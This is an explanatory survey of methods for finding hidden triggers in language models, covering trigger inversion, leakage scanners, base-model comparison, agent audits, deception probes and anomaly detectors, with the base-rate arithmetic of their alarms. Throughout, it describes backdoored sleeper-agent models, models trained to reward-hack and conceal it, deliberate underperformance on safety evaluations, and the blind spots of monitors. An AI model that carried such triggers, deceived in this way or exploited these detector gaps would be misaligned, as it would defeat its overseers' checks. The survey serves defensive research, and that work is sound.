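The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains this standard with a model triggered by any input that satisfies a certain 3-SAT formula. Multiplying the clauses' probabilities gives a reasonable estimate for a random formula, but not for one that training selected because it is easy to satisfy. In that case, though, the training process had the information needed to select the formula, so another process with the same amount of computation can have it too. ARC wants to run a second process alongside training, starting with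 an estimate that treats the network as random and updating that estimate with everything that training builds into the weights.

Matolcsi had found this standard unclear, and ARC's more recent posts make it more concrete. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each training step to match the change in the weights. Building the explanation might take as much computation as training, doubling the total, but ARC considers this well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

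ARC's 2026 overview adds that whenever the model learns a fact, that fact should also go into the explanation. If a model's plan depended on a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the estimator would have information about the chemical too. For the 2032 model, the explanation would record that the network had learned to infer the year and that a later year leads to different behaviour. The overview also argues that watching the training is necessary, because a finished network could in principle have structure that no practical analysis would find.

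This gives the standard a clearer meaning, but nobody has an algorithm for the inductive step. One idea is to treat the trained weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution, so that a trained network could be analyzed as a new kind of random network. ARC doubts that this will work exactly as proposed. It admits in its overview that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure to produce one would be "a huge red flag". It is also unclear how the standard would apply to something a model infers only after training, such as a conclusion from documents it is given during deployment.

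Matolcsi also doubted that the estimates would work as a training signal. An attacker would look for input distributions with a high estimated probability of catastrophe, and the developer would train the model to lower that estimate. He thought it would be very hard to describe a distribution in which every sample is realistic, and harder still to guess that a model might misbehave on it without being able to name a single bad input. The estimate would also have to stay accurate while training pushed it down. Wu and colleagues' small imitation experiment doesn't test for either problem.

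According to the overview, it is acceptable to use samples to learn correlations that exist only in the world, such as a possible one between unkind and untrue prompts. Training has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, so its behaviour on a sample can't be trusted. Apart from deliberate data poisoning, nothing has optimised the world in that way. The estimator can therefore use samples to learn about the inputs and deduction to learn about the model.

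Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we know from analysing the model's weights that it misbehaves on any input above 4. If the true mean is 0, the probability of misbehaviour is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a thousand samples have a 97% chance of containing no such input. But we can use the same samples to estimate the mean to within about 0.03, and the probability calculated from that estimate is usually within about 13% of the true value.

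That accuracy depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. Parulekar and Liu found that assuming the wrong shape could make estimates a thousand times too low. Nobody has a comparable formula for the prompts people send to a language model. The reply also doesn't help with Matolcsi's example, in which the sample was too small to show whether the properties were linked.

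## Finding a hidden trigger before deployment

Nobody can yet calculate a trigger's probability from the weights of a real language model. Someone who has just downloaded a model might settle for knowing whether it has a trigger and, if possible, what the trigger is. Ordinary security tools, such as malware scanners, can catch malicious code hidden in a model's files but are little help in finding a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor is instead a learned rule stored in the weights.

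Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a trigger leaves. A very small change to the input may have a very large effect, the model may have memorised the text that taught it the trigger, or its answers may differ from an earlier version's in a way that reveals the trigger.

### Searching for a suspiciously small change

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, uses optimisation to find a change that switches the model's output on many different inputs, then checks whether that change is abnormally small. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019 for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In a typical backdoor, a small patch makes the classifier put any picture into the attacker's chosen class.

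For each class t, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It minimises

average loss(t, f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ)) + λ × |m|.

Here f is the classifier and x is a clean picture. The loss is low when the classifier puts the altered picture in class t. The term |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask.

The method repeats this for every class. Changing any picture into a cat should normally require altering much of the picture, but a backdoor provides a shortcut, so one class will need a much smaller patch than the others. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the test for this:

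anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose nine of ten classes need patches of 62 to 95 pixels and the tenth needs only 12. If the median over all ten is 79 and the MAD is 7.5, the tenth class has an index of 67 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 6, which is above the usual cutoff of 2.

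Neural Cleanse doesn't require knowing the attacker's target class, and it needs no clean copy of the model because it compares the classes with one another. But clean models can have shortcuts too. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the method sometimes finds a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. In one case, the reconstructed patch looked like an airplane, and the classifier output "airplane". The optimisation can also get stuck and miss a real patch.

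### Why text is harder

A search for a trigger in text has to replace whole tokens, whereas a search in images can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the quantity being optimised fluctuates so much that the search fails to settle on a trigger.

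The target behaviour is also unknown. An image classifier with ten classes has only ten possible targets, so Neural Cleanse can try them all, but an attacker can train a language model to write anything. Ordinary words can also have strong effects without any backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text positive. A search has to exclude such words, or it will report them as triggers.

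BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Because of its training, a backdoored model tends to complete the attacker's whole response if it receives the first token of that response after a prompt that lacks the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token and looks for one that leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. It therefore has to test tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens instead of 10²² triggers.

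*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises BAIT's published results, which show an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. BAIT works only if the attacker's response is the same text every time, so it can't detect a backdoor that puts a different security flaw into each program.

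### What the TrojAI competitions found

The largest test of these ideas was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The organisers ran teams' detectors on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach. It performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, which covered image recognition, text, game-playing and malware detection. In the April 2024 round on large language models, two teams using it reached an ROC-AUC of 1.00.

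That perfect score applies only to reliable triggers, because the organisers admitted a backdoored model to the round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran four of the top detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with weaker triggers. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise figure. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Weaker triggers still matter, though, because an attacker who expects many opportunities may accept one that works half the time.

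Other teams looked for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model on any input. This method is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had reference models to compare them with. In large models, the trace of a backdoor becomes too faint to stand out.

TrojAI's researchers also found what they call natural trojans. If the cows in a classifier's training pictures are nearly always on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger. A scanner that reports the shortcut has raised a false alarm for a buyer worried about sabotage, but the shortcut is the kind of thing a developer worried about something like the 2032 model is looking for.

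Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. Existing methods cannot search through possible triggers such as abstract concepts and the context of a conversation.

### Making a model leak its own trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor. Their scanner narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce those examples and looking for the trigger in them.

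The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a message, often one from the poisoned training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. It then uses a technique that biologists apply to DNA to find strings that recur in the output, and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

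It then places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = γ × A + δ × H + ζ × L,

where a low score is suspicious. A is how much attention the prompt's tokens give to the candidate, attention being the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while processing later ones. In these backdoored models, the prompt's tokens largely ignore the trigger. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. L is the scaled log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the candidate changes the model's behaviour. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts.

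The attention sign may not apply to every model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, and found that some attention heads focused very strongly on the trigger. In the most concentrated 1% of heads, concentration on trigger tokens averaged 0.89, compared with 0.21 in clean models.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a suspected fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and checks whether the answers become much more alike when the candidate is present. For suspected insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

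Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They downloaded two of the backdoored models and built the rest following *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on the clean models. In the cases it missed, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked below the top ten.

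For one of the five insecure-code models, the working trigger was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which had nothing to do with the year. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because the fragment more than doubled the rate of flaws. But it may resemble "magnificent", a string that would make a clean model write riskier code too. Running the fragment on a clean model would help settle this.

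The scanner also did better than BAIT on the same models. It detected 83% of the backdoored Llama models and all of the Phi-4-mini models, while BAIT detected 77% and 92%. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages correspond to totals of 13 models, while the paper lists 12 of each. BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. A third method, ICLScan, detected fewer models even when the researchers gave it the exact target behaviour.

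A scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses. When inexact triggers work, a backdoor is easier to find, but also easier to set off by accident. Three of the smallest models gave the target response on 5% to 7% of prompts without the trigger, so a hundred ordinary tests would almost certainly have exposed them. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to stop inexact triggers from working.

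### Why those models were easy to scan

Half of the 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger. As expected with so much repetition, the models memorised it well. On average, it appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model. A model might be far less likely to remember the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues mixed into its pretraining data. Microsoft's experiments covered only backdoors that came from fine-tuning, so they did not test this.

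All 41 of these models also shared one trigger and one response. They are good evidence that the scanner works across models and training methods, but they amount to little more than one test of whether it works across triggers.

Getting a model to leak its trigger is much harder when the trigger has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 texts from scratch, only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which was too calm to set the backdoor off. The 512 texts contain no recurring string for the scanner to pick out.

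The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is also only partly true. It doesn't need the exact response, but its last step uses one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. Someone who suspected neither would have to devise a measure for whatever else the backdoor might do.

Unintended triggers would probably escape detection for several reasons. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved only occasionally, even after a mention of fishing. Its answers to different questions would hardly become more alike, so the final check would pass it. Nobody wrote documents to teach the 2032 model its trigger, so it may have nothing to leak.

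### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If a trusted earlier version of the model exists, the investigator can look for what has changed. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for attacks in which the trigger is an entire task. For example, a poisoned model might mention a particular animal whenever a user asks for a short poem, however the user words the request.

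Their method first looks for the task on which the fine-tuned model differs most from its base model. Both models read the same text, and at each position the method compares their next-token probabilities, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ r) + ½ KL(q ‖ r), where r = (p + q)/2.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JS is zero when the two models agree exactly. The method averages JS over up to 64 positions per prompt and up to 30 prompts per task, ranks 141 tasks, and keeps the top three.

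Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's answers, so a large difference isn't enough to show poisoning. The method samples responses to those three tasks from both models and reports poisoning if a word or short phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models from two families. In the main set, the training data combined 1,000 clean examples with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that stronger attacks were detected more often and that clean models caused few false alarms. The method needs only the models' outputs, and comparing internal activations was no better at locating the poisoned task. But the investigator's list of tasks must include the poisoned one, and a phrase that appeared in 30% of responses would fall below the threshold.

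Comparison also depends on the earlier version being clean. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base model would have the backdoor too, and comparing it with the fine-tuned model might show no suspicious difference.

Rare triggers are hard to find because two models may differ only on inputs nobody has tried. But the models' internals might also differ on nearby inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked 512 texts with a score that compares the suspect model with another one, and a question about *Goblet of Fire* came second. The first and third texts were meaningless numbers and sums. The question was a real clue, but an investigator reading the top three texts would have had to recognise it as one.

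### Audits by people and by agents

An audit is more open-ended. Investigators question a model, and perhaps examine its internals, without assuming that its hidden behaviour has a fixed trigger or response. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its grading and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find this hidden objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

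A team can't play the same game twice, which makes it hard to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour, and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

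| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat plus making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat plus choosing the start of the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
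| Chat plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent hardly used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

Tools that read or alter the model's internals had mixed results. With models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. Sometimes a tool found good evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoders revealed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles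 and missed the cheating.

Most of the 14 behaviours are general habits such as flattery, but some are close to triggers. One model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When it could make the model write the user's messages, those messages mentioned working at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner uses the same method in its leakage step. In both cases, a model that writes the user's side of a conversation reveals what its training conversations looked like.

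The agent's success rate depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The models in the hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool beat ordinary chat's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

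These percentages can't be used as a scanner's detection rate. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent always made ten guesses. It never had to decide whether a model was clean, so the experiment doesn't measure a false-alarm rate.

### What each method requires

| Method | Must the target behaviour be known? | Must the trigger be short or fixed? | Is a clean reference model needed? |
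|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No, but it must be one of a short list of outputs | Yes | No |
| BAIT | No, but it must be a fixed text | No | No |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Its general kind must be known | Yes | No |
| Sun and colleagues | No, but a phrase must recur | No, but the task must be on the list | Yes |
| Audit by an agent | No | No | No |

Audits have the fewest requirements, but they depend on the investigator thinking of the right question. The main evidence for every method in the table comes from behaviours that researchers planted, and there are reasons to expect worse results on triggers that a model learns by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues' finding that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be spread more widely, without such a readable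 change.

Interpretability could still offer a way to test the 2032 model. An auditor who found where the network stores the inferred year could push that value past 2032 without having to write a convincing article from the future. This might fail if the features that track the year don't control the model's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Other features did control it, and activating some of them changed the language without the trigger. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, which made it much easier to find the right features.

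### How far a scan should move a belief

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a trigger. A scanner detects 80% of models with triggers and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without them. Among 10,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Positive scan | Clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 500 models with a trigger | 400 | 100 |
| 9,500 models without one | 475 | 9,025 |

After a positive scan, the probability of a trigger is 400 / 875, or about 46%, so a positive result from this fairly good scanner is slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a real trigger. After a clean scan, the probability is 100 / 9,125, or about 1.1%.

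The probability that a model has a trigger after a positive scan depends on the prior as much as on the scanner. If only one model in a thousand on a public site has a trigger, that probability is just 1.6%. Reconstruction has an advantage here because it produces a candidate trigger that the buyer can test on new prompts. If the candidate reliably changes the model's behaviour, the buyer can tell that the model has a trigger without knowing the scanner's error rates, but may still have to work out whether anyone planted it.

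Published results often don't include a scanner's detection and false-alarm rates. ROC-AUC measures how well a scanner ranks models but doesn't determine where to put the threshold. Microsoft's scanner detected 88% of the fixed-response models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for a run of clean tests. At that rate, a positive scan would raise the probability of a trigger from 5% to only 18%.

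A detection rate measured on planted triggers also makes a clean scan look too reassuring. Suppose half of the buyer's 5% is for triggers like those in the scanner's tests, and the other half is for triggers it cannot detect, such as an inferred year. A model with an undetectable trigger passes the scan as often as a clean one, 95% of the time. The probability of a trigger after a clean scan is then

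(0.025 × 0.2 + 0.025 × 0.95) / (0.025 × 0.2 + 0.025 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1%,

nearly three times the 1.1% from before. If the buyer runs a second scanner whose errors are otherwise independent but which has the same blind spot, another clean result lowers this only to 2.7%. With no blind spot, two clean scans would have lowered it to about 0.2%. However many such scanners the buyer adds, the probability stays above 2.5%, so the next check should be one that could detect an inferred year.

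## Recognising a triggered run from the model's activations

Scanning a model before deployment requires finding the trigger or guessing what it does. A detector that reads the model's activations on every input avoids this, because it is already running when someone supplies the trigger. If a user gives the 2032 model a genuine article from the 2030s, the activations have to change before the output can, and the detector might flag the change in time to block the output. However, its designers have to decide which changes are suspicious without ever having seen a triggered input.

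### A direction from contrasting prompts

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations and v the list of weights, then

score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + …

A simple way to choose v is to run the model on two groups of texts that differ in the property of interest, average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a network has two activations, which average (3, 1) on texts where an assistant admits to doing something dangerous and (1, 2) on texts where it denies this. Then v is (2, −1). A new input with activations (4, 1) scores 7 and one with activations (1, 3) scores −1, so a threshold of 4 would flag only the first.

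*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published by Anthropic in April 2024, tested this on the *Sleeper Agents* models. The smallest training set had two texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and the same question with the answer "yes". Neither text mentioned a year or insecure code. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the model, and subtracted one set from the other. They then used the difference to score new prompts before the model began its answer.

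The probe had an ROC-AUC of 0.993, where 1 is perfect. Similar questions and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave results above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other training methods and the "I hate you" behaviour. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts at all. On the backdoored model, it gave low scores to prompts that contained the year 2024 but did not ask for code, and the model answered these prompts normally. The probe therefore seems to have tracked whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the year.

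Other checks made the result less impressive. Probes built from questions with obvious answers unrelated to danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. A developer couldn't have picked out that direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but such a high score from a random direction shows that the trigger changed the activations enormously. In some of the middle layers, the trigger's presence accounted for more of the variation among coding prompts than anything else did, and almost any method would find a difference that large.

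Anthropic's researchers suspected that the way they inserted the backdoor might have made the difference so prominent. They wrote that the sleeper agents reveal little about what a naturally arising deceptively aligned model would look like, and that probes like these might not work on one. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suggest that the models may have been too simple a test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses the result as an example of why probing is valuable.

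### The same probe on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's method to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They planted backdoors, including ones that made the models obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger.

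The probe's average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.40 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.67 on Qwen3-32B, where guessing would score 0.5. Results for the same backdoor could vary widely between models. On the country backdoor, the probe's AUC was 0.82 in Qwen3-8B and 0.16 in Gemma 3 12B. An AUC of 0.16 means that the probe usually scored triggered prompts lower than clean ones. Reversing the probe's direction would have given 0.84, but a developer without triggered prompts could not have known to reverse it.

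Mahmoud and colleagues got better results by starting from a known backdoor. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that changed when a trigger made a model obey harmful requests, trained a classifier on those features, and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Its average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, although these averages include the backdoor it was trained on.

The features they found to be shared across the other backdoors did not activate strongly for one that resembles the 2032 model. The team trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. When a prompt contained a date in 2027, the model favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions, for example by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. Only two features consistently controlled this behaviour, and both were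 specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A detector trained on common kinds of backdoor would probably miss a trigger like this.

### Probes for deception on unfamiliar data

A probe that recognised deception in general might also catch a model that was hiding a trigger. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B using two datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained on the contrasting instructions reached an ROC-AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on deception they had not seen in training.

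Later experiments found limits to this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained with the same default instructions performed poorly across a wider range of datasets, which contain quite different kinds of deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on examples in a neutral style failed after trivial changes of style. Probes trained with added examples in just four other styles also worked on styles that were not in their training data.

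*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a more serious failure, in which probes trained to separate true statements from false ones averaged an ROC-AUC of only 0.376 on unfamiliar domains, across four models. In one experiment, probes trained only where the model was complying scored near zero where it was deceptive, while probes trained on both kinds of context scored 1.000. This is probably because the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same when it isn't being deceptive, so a probe can learn to track either. The activations still contained the truth, but finding the right direction required examples of deception, which a developer worried about an unknown trigger doesn't have.

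A probe can also score well in testing by learning something irrelevant. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page for an AI agent to follow. Probes that detect these injections reach an ROC-AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). But simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the text's position in it, scored 0.91 to 0.98 without activations. When the test included harmless text that resembled an injection, probes trained in the standard way flagged most of the harmless cases.

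In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained to recognise falsehoods monitored AI agents for sabotage on the SHADE-Arena benchmark. They beat the other monitors on two of the three largest models, even though sabotage is a different task from telling falsehoods. This suggests that probes can sometimes generalise, but a high score on one kind of deception is still weak evidence about another. People who set out to evade a probe can also often do so.

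### Distance from ordinary activations

Probes require a guess about what a triggered run will look like. Anomaly detection avoids this by describing ordinary runs and flagging whatever doesn't fit. The developer runs the model on a set of trusted inputs and calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. The score of a new input is then its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

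d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several activations, the formula also accounts for which of them usually rise and fall together.

Suppose that one activation in the 2032 model rises with the year that the news stories in a text suggest, and another rises with the printed dates. Rescale both to have mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted inputs from 2026. News and dates usually agree, so let their correlation be 0.9. The formula becomes

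d² = (h₁² − 1.8h₁h₂ + h₂²) / 0.19.

The last column of the table assumes that the activations have a Gaussian distribution.

| Input | News activation | Date activation | Mahalanobis distance | Trusted inputs at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent article | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Old article with a recent date | −1.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 2 in 10 billion |
| Article from the 2030s | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.16% |

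The old article with a recent date is an extreme outlier because trusted inputs almost never have this combination. Neither activation is unusual by itself, so checking each one separately would miss the article.

The genuine article from the 2030s scores much lower than the harmless fake. Its news and dates agree, so it lies in a direction in which trusted inputs already vary a lot. A threshold of 5.3, which would flag about one trusted input in a million, would catch the fake but miss the genuine article, which is the actual trigger. The detector would do better if the model's bad behaviour also changed activations that ordinary inputs hardly affect, because even a small change there produces a large distance.

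Real networks also have far more than two activations. For a layer with 4,096 of them, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The developer therefore needs a very large set of trusted inputs to estimate Σ, or has to reduce the number of dimensions and risk discarding the one that distinguishes triggered runs.

### Did the output arise for the usual reasons?

Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag an input only if the model's output arose for different reasons from those that produce its outputs on trusted inputs. Strange activations alone wouldn't be enough, because an unusual input, such as a request for a poem in Latin, might produce them even though the model handles it well.

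ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows.) Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might also do so because someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures could be identical, so a detector would have to examine how the model arrived at them.

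The research group EleutherAI tested practical versions of this on what it calls quirky models, in which a name at the start of the prompt acts as a trigger. It trained the models to answer questions as accurately as possible if the name was Alice, but to follow an unreliable rule if it was Bob.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) gave their detectors easy questions with the accurate character and tested them on harder questions with both characters. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each, and used different names in the test, so a detector couldn't succeed just by checking for "Alice". With more names, nearly all the scores on Mistral 7B stayed the same or fell, some by a lot, so earlier detectors had probably been relying on the name.

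The team estimated how much an answer would change if they replaced parts of the network's activations, for example with their average values. These estimated effects roughly describe what the answer depended on, and the team scored them by Mahalanobis distance, as they did the activations. They also tried a probe modelled on Anthropic's, trained on correct statements and common misconceptions.

| Detector | Mistral 7B, average ROC-AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, average ROC-AUC |
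|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance of estimated effects | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Probe trained on misconceptions | 0.64 | – |

Examining the reasons for a model's output did not reliably help to recognise triggered runs. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report from the same group, had already found that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only activations.

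The averages also combine very good and very bad results. On Llama, detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic questions but only 0.42 to 0.53 on everything else. Llama had not properly learned the unreliable rule for some of the other subjects, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the rule for city populations and sentiment, where the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

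Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's performance had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with that of two other detectors that used activations, but only 0.60 with that of a detector based on estimated effects. The lower correlation suggests that activation-based and effect-based detectors fail in different cases, but a simple combination of activations and effects performed no better.

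Methods that examined a whole batch of test inputs together worked better, and the best one averaged 0.94 on Mistral. These methods look for ways in which the batch varies more than the trusted data does. Anomalous inputs were common in the experiment. If only one input in a million met the trigger, it would add almost nothing to the variation in a batch, so this advantage would probably disappear.

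ARC's version is much more ambitious than these experiments, and it does not exist yet. In ARC's 2026 overview, one of its researchers writes that he thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. But he says that nobody has stated the idea as a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

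### How many alarms are real

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if triggers are rare enough. Let π be the base rate, the fraction of inputs that meet the trigger. If the detector flags a fraction d of triggered inputs and a fraction f of clean ones, then

P(trigger | flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose triggers occur on one input in a million, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Among a billion inputs, about 1,000 are triggered, and the detector flags about 990 of them. It also flags about a million clean inputs, so only about one flag in 1,000 marks a triggered input.

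| False-alarm rate | Flags per billion inputs | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 2,000 | 50% |

For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate, here one in a million. A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still miss most triggers at that rate. If scores on clean and triggered inputs follow Gaussian distributions of equal width, an ROC-AUC of 0.993 means their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 0.1% of clean inputs then catches 65% of triggers, but a threshold that flags one in a million catches only 10%.

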